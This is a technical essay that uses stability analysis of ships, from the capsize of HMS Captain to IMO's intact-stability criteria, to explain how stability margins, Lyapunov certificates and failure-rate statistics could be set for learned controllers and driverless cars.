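HMS *Captain*, a British warship with gun turrets and a full set of sails, capsized in a gale off Cape Finisterre early on 7 September 1870. Of the about 500 people on board, 18 survived, according to Naval Gazing's *HMS Captain Part 2* (2021). Cowper Coles, who had invented the turret, designed the ship with a low deck, and the builders completed it heavily overweight, which lowered the deck further. An inclining test that July gave a metacentric height that alarmed nobody.

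HMS *Monarch*, a turret ship with high sides, sailed in the same fleet and survived. Reed compares the two ships' curves. Up to 16° of heel, *Captain* had a slightly longer righting arm than *Monarch*, and so a slightly greater metacentric height. At 16°, the edge of *Captain*'s deck went underwater.

| | *Captain* | *Monarch* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest righting arm | 10¾ inches (27 cm), at 21° | over 21 inches (about 55 cm), at 40° |
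| Largest righting moment | about 6,900 foot-tons | about 15,000 foot-tons |
| Angle of vanishing stability | 54½° | well beyond 54½° |
| Greatest safe heel in a squall | 9° | 27½° |
| Greatest safe moment of a steady wind | 1,771 foot-tons | 6,146 foot-tons |

Each ship's largest moment is its largest righting arm multiplied by its displacement. The two safe limits come from W. J. M. Rankine's report to an Admiralty committee after the loss of *Captain*. Rankine assumed that each ship was also rolling in a long swell and reserved part of the curve for that motion. A few hours before it capsized, *Captain* was sailing at a heel of 14°.

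Reed uses the area under the curves to show the effect of a gust. Suppose both ships are sailing at 14° and the wind suddenly rises to a strength that would hold *Monarch* steady at 20°. At first the wind's moment exceeds the righting moment, so each ship picks up speed as it rolls and swings past 20°. It stops only if the righting moment, now larger than the wind's, absorbs the energy the ship gained earlier in the swing. *Monarch* stops at 26° and returns to 20°. *Captain* still has some of that energy at 34°, where its shrinking righting moment has fallen back to the wind's moment. Beyond that angle the wind's moment is larger, and the ship rolls over. If the wind had risen slowly, *Captain* could have leaned past 20° safely.

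Accounts of the disaster differ over the angles. Naval Gazing gives 34° as the point of no return, but in Reed's calculation that angle applies only to one particular gust, and the righting arm lasts until 54½°. Reed was not a neutral witness, as he had been the Navy's Chief Constructor, built *Monarch* and opposed *Captain*, but Rankine ranked the two ships the same way using a different method. Other ships in the *Treatise* show the same effect of high sides. The frigate *Inconstant* had a slightly smaller metacentric height than *Iron Duke*, 2.8 feet against 3.0, but its deck was more than 15 feet above the water, and it still had a righting moment when lying on its side.

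The Admiralty began to calculate stability at large angles only in 1867 or 1868, when Reed was reviewing proposals for low-sided ships with sails. Control engineers who report only gain and phase margins describe stability near an operating point, much as the people who inclined *Captain* measured the ship's stability only at small angles.

### The same curve for policies A and B

The example pendulum has a righting curve too. Hold the rod still at a tilt $\theta$ and measure the torque that pushes it back towards upright. With a gain $K$ and a torque limit $L$, the net restoring torque for a tilt to one side is

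$$R(\theta) = \min(K\theta,\, L) - 10\sin\theta.$$

Policy A, with its gain of 15, reaches its limit of 7 N·m at 26.7°. Beyond that angle gravity's torque keeps rising while the policy's stays constant, and the net torque falls to zero where $10\sin\theta = 7$, at 44.4°. Policy B, with its gain of 30, reaches its limit of 4 N·m at 7.6°, and its net torque falls to zero at 23.6°.

The area under A's curve is the work the motor does against the tilt minus the work gravity does with it. The motor does 1.63 J up to 26.7°, then another 2.16 J at a constant 7 N·m up to 44.4°. Gravity does $10(1-\cos 44.4°)$, or 2.86 J, which leaves 0.94 J. The same calculation for B gives 0.54 J.

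| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial slope | 5 N·m/rad | 20 N·m/rad |
| Largest net torque | 2.5 N·m, at 26.7° | 2.7 N·m, at 7.6° |
| Net torque vanishes at | 44.4° | 23.6° |
| Area under the curve | 0.94 J | 0.54 J |
| Hardest knock the area guarantees against | 1.37 rad/s | 1.04 rad/s |
| Hardest knock it survives, with friction | about 1.6 rad/s | about 1.2 rad/s |

B has four times the slope and a slightly higher peak, but it stops being able to recover the pendulum at little more than half the tilt. An engineer who ranked the two controllers by their behaviour near upright would choose the one that fails at the smaller tilt. Ranking *Captain* and *Monarch* by metacentric height would have led to the same mistake.

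### Why the area is the level of a Lyapunov function

The two rows on knocks need some theory. Take a closed loop $\dot{x} = f(x)$ with set point $x^*$. A function $V$ is a Lyapunov function on some region around $x^*$ if

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \dot{V}(x) = \nabla V(x)^\top f(x) < 0 \quad\text{for every other } x.$$

The last condition means that $V$ falls along every trajectory. Hence a trajectory that starts where $V$ is at most $c$ can never climb above $c$. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, define the critical level as the largest $c$ for which this works:

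$$c_{\max} = \sup\{\,c > 0 : \dot{V}(x) < 0 \text{ for every } x \neq x^* \text{ with } V(x) \le c\,\}.$$

If the set of states below that level is bounded and lies inside the region where the conditions hold, the whole set is in the region of attraction.

For the pendulum, with angular velocity $\omega$, the natural choice is the total energy:

$$V(\theta,\omega) = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 + \int_0^\theta R(s)\,ds.$$

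The first term is the energy of motion. The second is the work needed to tilt the rod slowly to $\theta$, which is the pendulum's righting energy up to that angle. Since $\dot\omega = -R(\theta) - 0.5\,\omega$,

$$\dot{V} = \omega\,(-R(\theta) - 0.5\,\omega) + R(\theta)\,\omega = -0.5\,\omega^2.$$

Friction reduces the energy whenever the rod moves, so $\dot V$ is zero only at the instants when the rod stops. LaSalle's invariance principle then shows that the rod must end upright, because that is the only position between −44.4° and 44.4° where it can stay at rest.

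Under policy A, the rod must pass 44.4° to fall, and $V$ is at least 0.94 J there. A rod that starts inside that angle with less energy therefore cannot fall. For this system, the naval measure, the area under the righting curve, is also the critical level of the Lyapunov function. A knock of 1.37 rad/s gives an upright rod exactly 0.94 J, which explains the fifth row of the table. The sixth row is higher because friction absorbs energy as the rod swings outward. The Lyapunov argument uses friction only to show that the rod eventually comes to rest, so it certifies less than the whole region of attraction.

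The match holds only if the torque depends on the present tilt alone. When policy B runs at 20 hertz, its average delay is 25 milliseconds, and the energy near the set point grows at a rate of about $(30 \times 0.025 - 0.5)\,\omega^2$. The static curve still encloses 0.54 J, but $V$ is no longer a Lyapunov function, so that figure does not guarantee recovery.

### How engineers certify a region for a neural network

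For most neural policies nobody can write down a suitable energy, so engineers train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, set out a typical procedure. They first train the policy to copy a linear controller designed for the linearised machine, because joint training from random weights often fails. Then they train the Lyapunov network alone, to give it a sensible shape for that policy, and finally both networks together. The loss at a sampled state $x$ is

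$$\max\bigl(0,\; V(x^+) - V(x) + \delta\bigr),$$

where $x^+$ is the state one time step later and $\delta$ is the drop they demand. The loss is zero where $V$ falls by at least $\delta$. Some of their networks have a structure that makes $V$ zero at the set point and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights, which leaves only the decrease to check.

A loss of zero on the samples proves nothing about the states between them, so the training program searches for counterexamples. It starts from random states, repeatedly moves each in the direction that increases $V(x^+) - V(x)$, and adds any violations it finds to the training data.

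Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, measured how much this search matters on a cart that balances a pole. They stopped some runs before the counterexample stage and simulated the resulting policies from sampled starting states. Every policy passed the simulations, but none passed a search for counterexamples, and none could be proved stable. After the counterexample stage, all of them passed all three checks. The early policies may have been stable, since a violation shows only that $V$ fails as a proof, but the simulations could not show whether they were.

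The first stage of their method addresses a different weakness, which is that a valid Lyapunov function can still certify a needlessly small region. Following a theorem by Zubov, they train $V$ to approach 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, using training states from both sides of the current estimate of that edge. They also enlarge the training area whenever simulated trajectories pass outside it and still return to equilibrium.

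A proof has to cover every state in a continuous region. Bound propagation does this by passing whole ranges of values through the equations. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that policy A's net restoring torque is positive for every tilt from 0.2 to 0.4 rad (11° to 23°). Over that range the policy's torque lies between 3 and 6 N·m, and gravity's between 1.99 and 3.89 N·m. The guaranteed minimum of the difference is 3 − 3.89 = −0.89 N·m, which is too low to prove the claim. The true minimum is about 1.0 N·m, but the calculation subtracts gravity's torque at 0.4 rad from the policy's torque at 0.2 rad. If the engineer splits the range in half, the guaranteed minimum is 3 − 2.96 = 0.04 N·m from 0.2 to 0.3 rad and 4.5 − 3.89 = 0.61 N·m from 0.3 to 0.4 rad. Both are positive, which completes the proof. Verification programs use the same method, called branch and bound, to prove that $V$ decreases.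 They compute bounds over boxes that span every dimension of the state and split each box that fails.

The alternatives are more exact but usually scale worse. A constraint solver such as dReal searches for a state that violates the condition, and certifies the region if it can prove that none exists. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use mixed-integer programming, which represents each neuron exactly, with a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that exact methods are hard to extend to large state spaces and deep networks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that interval methods, which are cruder, often give useless bounds over large regions. Better relaxations help. On a pendulum, Li and colleagues needed 3.6 seconds with an extended bound-propagation program and almost 25 minutes with dReal.

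Very close to the set point, the decrease of $V$ shrinks to zero, and rounding errors can hide its sign. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos choose part of their Lyapunov function so that they can prove the decrease by hand inside a small ball around the set point, and they use the solver outside it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the set point from the check, so they prove only that the machine gets close to the set point, not that it settles exactly there.

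The last step is to find the largest valid level set. Even if a program has proved that $V$ falls everywhere inside a box, a fast-moving machine could still leave the box and enter states the proof doesn't cover. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the smallest value of $V$ in a band just outside the box, wide enough to contain every state the machine can reach from inside in one step. Any level below that value is safe, because to leave the box the machine would have to land in the band, where $V$ is higher than it was at the start, and $V$ can only fall. They then extend the box ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring fails the check.

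### How large the certified regions are

Li and colleagues report the largest published increase in the size of these regions. They compared their regions with those from earlier methods on the same machines. The evidence is weaker for systems with more state variables.

| Machine | State variables | Region size | Best earlier method | Evidence | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | Proof | 3.6 seconds |
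| Cart and pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | Proof | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 6.6 million | 45 | Search for counterexamples | see below |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | none | Over a million simulated flights | none |

For the six-variable drone, the program took 58 hours to check a weaker property, that the drone never leaves a certain smaller set once inside it. Staying in that set does not guarantee that the drone returns to its set point, so the set is not a certified region. In the twelve-variable case, longer searches often still found violations of the decrease condition, although every simulated flight converged.

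The sizes are areas or volumes in the space of states, so they exaggerate progress in high dimensions. The six-variable region has about 150,000 times the volume of its predecessor, which is equivalent to reaching about 7.3 times as far in each of six directions. On the pendulum, a sixfold gain in area is equivalent to reaching about 2.5 times as far in each direction.

The size of the certified region also depends heavily on the machine and on the shape of $V$. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified an average area of 821 rad·rad/s for an inverted pendulum in a little over four minutes. Their motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal, while policy A's can exert only 70% of it, and their training range extends 12 radians either side, nearly two full turns. These differences help explain why the area looks so large next to a fall at 44°. A plain quadratic function,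 the simplest candidate for $V$, certified 324 on the same pendulum. On a second task, in which a vehicle follows a circular path, the quadratic function did better than every neural one, averaging 56 against 24 for the best of them. In another pendulum test, they changed one setting that limits how stretched the level sets can be, retrained both networks, and got areas from 232 to 1,511.

Competent naval architects with the same hull, loading and openings will calculate nearly the same angle of vanishing stability, but control engineers with the same policy can certify regions of very different sizes. Each certified region is only the part of the region of attraction that can be proved with a particular $V$. For a controller that levitates an iron ball, Hu and colleagues found numerically that $V$ also decreases well outside their guaranteed region. A rule that demanded a minimum certified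 region would therefore be cautious, provided the proof is correct. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems gave invalid guarantees because they did not make the set point an equilibrium.

### One axis or many

A ship's righting-arm curve has one horizontal axis, the heel angle, because an ordinary hull is by far least stable in roll. A few numbers can therefore summarize the curve, and in the 1880s the Admiralty gave its captains a form with the metacentric height, the angle of greatest stability and the angle at which stability vanishes.

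Even for a pendulum, the limit has to account for both tilt and speed. At rest, policy A can recover from any tilt short of 44.4°, but at a tilt of 30° its energy guarantee covers outward speeds only up to 0.70 rad/s. A drone with twelve state variables has many more such combinations, and nobody knows beforehand which of them is the weakest. Even a good policy may cover little of the space. For the cart and pole, the region that Li and colleagues found fills less than 1% of the box in which they trained, so states drawn at random from the box would almost always fall outside the region.

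A region of attraction can also have gaps, so a controller may survive a hard knock but fail under a gentler one. Suppose policy A measures the tilt from the nearest upright position, so that a full turn counts as zero. A knock of 2 rad/s then topples the rod, but within a narrow range of much higher speeds, the rod swings through a whole turn and arrives back at the top slowly enough for the policy to catch it. The smallest knock that defeats a controller is therefore a better measure of its margin than the hardest one it survives, and a better counterpart to the angle of vanishing stability. Finding that smallest knock requires a search in every direction. Trained networks can also fail at isolated points inside a region that has passed many tests.

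A designer could still describe a certified region in something like the Admiralty's form, by reporting the largest tilt, speed and payload error that fit inside it together. These limits would leave out much of the region, but an operator could use them.

### A certificate holds for its model

Every proof so far concerns equations that may not describe the real machine exactly. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, tested how well certificates survive a modest error. They trained neural Lyapunov functions on the nominal equations of three systems, then ran a verification program that allowed for a stated range of uncertainty. In two of the three cases, the program could no longer certify any region. One of these was a metre-long rod under a simple linear controller, where the distance from the pivot to the rod's centre could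 be off by 4 centimetres. Functions trained to account for the uncertainty passed after 20 to 43 seconds of checking. Plain ellipsoids also passed, but with smaller regions. Without the uncertainty, the functions trained on the nominal equations had the largest regions, so a region's size does not show how well it tolerates errors in the model.

Sometimes the model is itself a trained network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that replaces the equations of a planar drone with a small network that approximates them, because verification programs handle such networks more easily. A proof on this benchmark applies only to the approximation. To extend it to the drone, an engineer would need to bound the approximation error and show that $V$ still decreases when the error is as large as that bound allows.

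Ships have the same problem in a milder form. The curve depends on how the hull is built and loaded, and *Captain* left the yard heavier and lower in the water than its designer intended. An inclining test and a draught reading on the finished ship correct most of that error, whereas a controller's designer has to identify masses, friction, delays and motor limits separately, and some of these change with wear. The curve also assumes still water. Reed mentions a sailing ship with a metacentric height of at least 3 feet and a curve that indicated great resistance to capsizing. It was carrying cotton home under a great deal of sail when a squall in the Indian Ocean overturned it, probably while it was badly placed on a wave.

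## How minimum margins were set from accident records

A righting-arm curve describes a ship's resistance to capsizing, but not how much is enough. For cargo and passenger ships, IMO's 2008 code sets six minimum values, called the general criteria. The table applies them to the two barges from the previous section, which have the same weight and centre of gravity but different deck heights.

| Quantity | Minimum | Deck at 4 m | Deck at 5 m |
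|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve up to 30° | 0.055 m·rad | 0.080 | 0.112 |
| Area up to 40° | 0.09 m·rad | 0.085 | 0.196 |
| Area between 30° and 40° | 0.03 m·rad | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| Longest righting arm at 30° or more | 0.20 m | 0.16 m | 0.52 m |
| Angle at which the arm is longest | 25° | 21° | 32° |
| Metacentric height | 0.15 m | 0.58 m | 0.58 m |

If an opening in the hull goes under water before the heel reaches 40°, the areas count only up to the angle at which it submerges. The lower barge has almost four times the required metacentric height but still fails four of the six criteria, while the higher barge passes all six.

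IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the International Code on Intact Stability, 2008* (2008) describe how to compare the severity of such criteria by converting each into the highest centre of gravity, KG, that would satisfy it. On the lower barge, whose KG is 4.0 m, the minimum righting arm allows a KG of 3.92 m, the area between 30° and 40° allows 3.75 m, and the angle of the peak allows only 3.45 m. The lowest figure is the limit, so the crew would have to lower the centre of gravity by more than half a metre. On the higher barge the limit is 4.42 m.

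IMO recommends a minimum metacentric height of 0.35 m for single-deck fishing vessels. It accepts 0.10 m for ships carrying timber on deck if their righting-lever curves meet a different set of minimums.

### Rahola's method and the casualty records

The method behind the criteria dates from 1939, when the Finnish naval architect Jaakko Rahola compared the righting arms of ships that had capsized with those of ships that had sailed safely. In the 1960s, a working group at IMO repeated the comparison with more ships. Governments filled in a form for each casualty (a ship that capsized or heeled dangerously) and sent stability data for ships with a safe record. The first analysis covered 106 casualties and 110 safe ships, and IMO adopted the resulting criteria in 1968. A second analysis in 1985 covered 166 casualties and broadly confirmed the first.

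The group first picked eight candidate measures, including the metacentric height, the righting arm at 20° and 30°, the angle of vanishing stability and the area under the righting-arm curve. All describe a ship at rest in still water. The members knew that waves change the curve, but they saw no other practical option.

The numbers reflect the accidents in the 1985 records, where most of the ships were shorter than 60 metres. About 72% of the casualties happened in estuaries, along coastlines or in other restricted waters, and about 75% happened in rough seas with winds between force 4 and force 10. In about 30% of cases the ship heeled dangerously but survived.

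To find a threshold for one quantity, the group drew two curves. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of casualties in which the quantity was below $x$, and $F_2(x)$ the same share for safe ships. The threshold is the value where

$$F_1(x) = 1 - F_2(x),$$

so that the share of casualties below it equals the share of safe ships above it. For the righting arm at 30° in cargo ships, the curves cross at 0.22 m and 77.8%. About 22% of the casualties had a longer arm than that, and about 22% of the safe ships had a shorter one.

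The group also used Rahola's technique, plotting the casualties' values next to those of the safe ships and drawing a limiting line between them. IMO calls this type of analysis "not entirely rigorous" because it rests partly on intuition and leaves room for arbitrary judgement, but says it gave acceptable results in practice.

### What the threshold does and does not separate

IMO interprets the crossing point to mean that a ship above the threshold is as likely to capsize as a ship below it is to survive. That would be true only if half of all ships capsized. Suppose 100 ships in a fleet of 100,000 capsize in a year. By the cargo-ship figures, about 78 of the capsized ships and 22,200 of the survivors lie below the threshold, and about 22 capsized ships and 77,700 survivors lie above it. The yearly risk is then about 0.35% below the threshold and 0.03% above it. This 12-fold difference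 in risk is useful to a regulator, but more than 99% of the ships below the threshold would survive the year.

IMO rejected raising the threshold until every known casualty fell below it as too severe, because this would have required unrealistic righting arms. It offers two explanations for the overlap between the casualties and the "safe" ships. Some of the "safe" ships may have been lucky with the weather, or a single quantity may not be enough to judge a ship. In 1974, Krappinger and Sharma published an analysis that considered several quantities together, but it came too late to influence the criteria.

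Small samples make the crossing point uncertain too. With about 60 ships in each group, chance can shift a share of 78% by about ten percentage points either way. The naval architect Wendel had already shown in 1965 that Rahola's original sample was too small to give statistically significant results.

Judgement also shaped the final values. The group rounded its results after discussion, and the code now requires 0.20 m at 30° or more, slightly less than the 0.22 m at which the cargo-ship curves cross. The group dropped the angle of vanishing stability because its values scattered too widely. This is a reason for caution about regulating a learned controller by its region of attraction, the closest counterpart to that angle, since a quantity can have an exact definition and a clear physical meaning and still be a poor basis for a minimum value.

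Critics later argued that the 1968 criteria should apply only to ships up to 100 metres long, because the data came from small ships. In response, IMO added a weather criterion in 1985. Its designers had fitted the assumed wind speed to past experience.

### What the same study would need for controllers

An equivalent study of learned controllers needs a quantity that engineers can measure before a failure, a record of failures, and a record of safe operation under comparable conditions. New controllers must also be similar enough to old ones for the old records to apply.

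Simulation can supply failures easily. An engineer could train a thousand policies for the example pendulum, measure several margins for each, and then hit each one with random knocks. The engineer might find, as the comparison of policies A and B already suggests, that the area under the torque curve predicts which policy survives the harder knock and the slope near upright does not. The weakness of such a study is that the engineer chooses the knocks, whereas the ships in the casualty records met real storms.

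Records of safe operation need as much care as records of failure. If an operator sends one robot out in calm weather and another in gales, their failure records will partly reflect the weather. The ship data had a similar problem, since a ship with a short righting arm could have a safe record because it never met a severe storm.

One study could combine ships of different designs because a righting arm has the same physical meaning on every hull. The same is true of several control margins. A delay margin of 30 milliseconds means the same thing whichever network produced it, and so does a value of 1.6 rad/s for the smallest knock that causes failure. If a study of many policies established a minimum for such a margin, engineers could check a retrained policy against it even though that policy had no failure record of its own. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

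### Safety margins for reinforcement learning

An early attempt to calibrate a margin for learned policies is *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by Grushin, Woods and colleagues, which they expanded in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They studied policies that play Atari video games, and asked how many mistakes a policy can afford at a given moment. Let $R$ be the discounted reward from time $t$ onwards, and let $\pi'(t,n)$ be a policy that acts at random for $n$ steps and then continues as the trained policy $\pi$ would. The "true criticality" of the moment is the average reward that the random actions cost:

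$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R].$$

The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this loss stays within a chosen tolerance. In the table-tennis game Pong, the margin is large while the ball is far away and small when it is about to reach the paddle.

Computing the true criticality requires simulating the future many times, which is too slow during a game. The team instead used a proxy that can be read from the network instantly, the gap between its scores for the best and worst available actions. A large gap suggests that the choice matters. For each policy, they collected 1,000 pairs of proxy and true values and found the loss that 95% of cases stayed below at each level of the proxy. The resulting lookup table converts the proxy into a margin. In tests on separate data, the 95% limits held in 93 to 100% of cases.

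IMO had calibrated a proxy in a similar way for small fishing vessels, many of which lack the drawings needed to calculate a righting-arm curve. Its experts used data from 119 vessels to estimate the metacentric height that would give a righting arm of 0.20 m at 30°. The estimate was too low for about half of the vessels, so they added 0.125 m, which made it high enough for about 85% of them.

In the shooting game Beamrider, the lowest 5% of margins contained 47% of the losses for a policy trained with the A3C algorithm and 22% for a policy trained with APE-X. If margins and losses were unrelated, the share would be about 5%.

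The warnings also came late. With a tolerance of one unit of reward, the A3C policy's margin (the number of random actions it could take within that tolerance) averaged 9.2 over a whole game, 3.4 four steps before it lost, and 2.5 one step before. The APE-X policy's margin averaged 4.7 over the game and was still 4.5 four steps before it lost. It fell to 2.5 two steps before the loss and to 2.0 at the last step, when an overseer would have almost no time to act.

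A deeper problem is that the measure depends on the policy's own behaviour. If a policy is already making a fatal mistake, random actions do little further harm, so the true criticality is low just when the danger is greatest. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the proxy to stay high in such moments, because the network has learned from similar situations in which a good choice did matter. But the proxy may not be high if the network fails to recognise the danger. A naval architect, by contrast, can calculate a ship's righting arm without knowing how its captain will handle it.

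Each lookup table is also specific to one policy. The A3C proxy comes from action probabilities and the APE-X proxy from predicted rewards, so no single minimum value could apply to both. The number of tolerable random actions is easier to compare, but its meaning still depends on the game and how long each action lasts. The team left transfer from simulators to real machines for later work.

### Successors in robotics

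Most later work tries to detect failures while a robot performs a task. *SAFE* (2025) comes closest to the naval method because it uses both failures and successes. It runs vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and labels each run as failed or successful. It then trains a detector on some tasks and tests it on others.

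These detectors need an alarm threshold, and many set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to limit the rate of errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest alarm score from each calibration run and sets the threshold so that 90% of those scores lie below it. A new run of the same kind then triggers the alarm about 10% of the time. The paper reports the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. The naval threshold is the point where the equivalent shares for ships are equal, which was 77.8% for cargo ships.

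*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its thresholds on successful runs only. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, which matter more for safety. The limit on false alarms is also no longer guaranteed when the robot's conditions differ from those in the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered runs makes it more reliable when conditions change.

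*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a new fall predictor for walking robots with an existing one, SafeFall. SafeFall's safety score tends to drop sharply just before the robot falls. The new predictor's score declines earlier and more gradually, which gives a safety system more time to intervene.

Other researchers use margins with a direct physical meaning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) measures how far a power grid run by a learned controller is from its thermal limits, and reports the worst case as well as the average. This margin does not depend on the controller's own estimate of its situation, and engineers could compare it between policies.

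*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) is the nearest of these to a rule for approving a controller before use. It tests a policy under noise, delay and drift, and gives it the score

$$f = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,C + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right),$$

where $v$ is the rate of safety violations, $C$ measures the worst 5% of outcomes, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a share of the test's length. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The main measure of the method's success is the "false-go" rate, the share of approved policies that fail, and in doubtful cases a conventional controller takes over. The weights come from the designers' knowledge of the field, much as judgement shaped the ship criteria. But the ship criteria predict an event that anyone can recognise, a capsize or a dangerous heel, whereas failure here is itself a low score. Records of real accidents would be needed to find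 out whether 0.8 is the right limit.

### How much a clean record proves

Without a calibrated margin, an operator can still count failures. Suppose they occur independently and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

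A thousand hours without a failure support a claim of at most 3 failures per thousand hours. To claim at most one failure per 10,000 hours, the operator needs 30,000 hours without a failure. A single failure in that time raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of operating hours, and three failures raise it to about $7.8/n$.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their best-known figure: a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula gives the same distance, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million.

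The assumption of independence is doubtful for a controller that repeatedly meets similar situations. A long record without failures may mean that the software is reliable, or that the car keeps repeating an easy route. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor takes the second possibility seriously, further failure-free driving can eventually reduce their confidence that the software meets a given failure rate.

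Software changes are a larger problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that every new version needs some road testing of its own. On a strict count, an operator who retrains a policy after 30,000 clean hours starts again from zero, whatever the rules on software updates permit. A ship's hull stays the same between refits, so its record stays useful longer.

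Bayesian methods can recover some of the lost evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines road miles with the developer's confidence before testing, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to a new version of a system. In its example, a developer has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough when combined with its prior confidence to support a claim of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The new version needs no further testing if the developer is certain that it is no worse than the old one, but must drive about 19 million fatality-free miles if the developer is only 99% sure.

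That one per cent of doubt matters a lot, and a developer may struggle to justify even 99% confidence in a retrained network. Measured margins could help. If the new version's delay margin and certified region were at least as large as the old one's, there would be some evidence beyond the developer's word that it is no worse. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), other researchers have linked such methods to staged deployment, in which the fleet grows only as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

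Simple mileage counts are still useful. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a specialist mailing list recommends checking a claim under the most favourable assumption, "invariance of everything". If there are too few miles to support the claim even when nothing has changed, the claim is too optimistic.

### The record of a driverless fleet

The largest published record of this kind comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September the company presented its results as crashes avoided for the first time. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

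| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

An independent study over about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

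The most serious category includes about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate, so the conclusion is secure for the fleet as a whole.

The evidence is weaker for individual cities. The robotaxis had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles around Atlanta, but $3/n$ gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles there, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, they drove 67.1 million miles without a serious crash, so the bound is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

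The same arithmetic applies to software versions, which Waymo pools because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. A single version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate of such crashes is lower than that of human drivers. Crashes that cause any injury are frequent enough to test with fewer miles. If a version drove 10 million miles at the fleet's present rate, it would have about seven injury crashes. The upper bound on its injury crash rate would be 1.3 per million miles, about a third of the human rate. Operators could therefore use frequent, minor outcomes to check each version, but they would have to assume that serious crashes follow the same pattern. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles.

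The record also breaks down crashes by situation, as the first part of the naval analysis did for ships. Waymo had 15 injury crashes in intersection collisions, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 in front-to-rear collisions, compared with 169 for human drivers. These make up nearly half of its injury crashes, although the counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

Like the early ship data, these figures apply to limited conditions. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The figures also describe a complete service in which the cars can request information from remote staff, so they don't measure the reliability of any one learned controller on its own.

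Waymo publishes a list of crashes and the miles driven in each area. A regulator could use this record to set a maximum crash rate, but not a minimum margin, because it contains no measurement comparable to a ship's righting arm. For a study like the one in the 1960s, Waymo would also need to publish some physical quantity, such as the spare braking distance, for the seconds before each crash and for a sample of ordinary driving.

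## Wind, waves and other disturbances

The general criteria set a minimum size for the righting-arm curve without specifying the wind or waves a ship must withstand. IMO's weather criterion, another mandatory part of the 2008 code, specifies one severe situation and compares the energy that wind and waves put into the ship with the energy the ship can absorb before it capsizes.

### The weather criterion as an energy balance

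The calculation assumes that the ship has lost all power and lies side-on to a storm. It has three steps.

1. A steady wind heels the ship to the angle where the righting arm equals the wind's lever, which is the wind's heeling moment divided by the ship's weight.
2. Waves roll the ship from that angle towards the wind.
3. At the end of this roll a gust strikes, with a lever 1.5 times the steady one, and the ship swings away from the wind.

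During the swing, the ship gains energy until it reaches the angle where the righting arm equals the gust's lever. Beyond that angle it loses energy. Let $a$ be the area between the gust's lever and the righting-arm curve before that angle, and $b$ the area after it. The rule requires

$$b \ge a.$$

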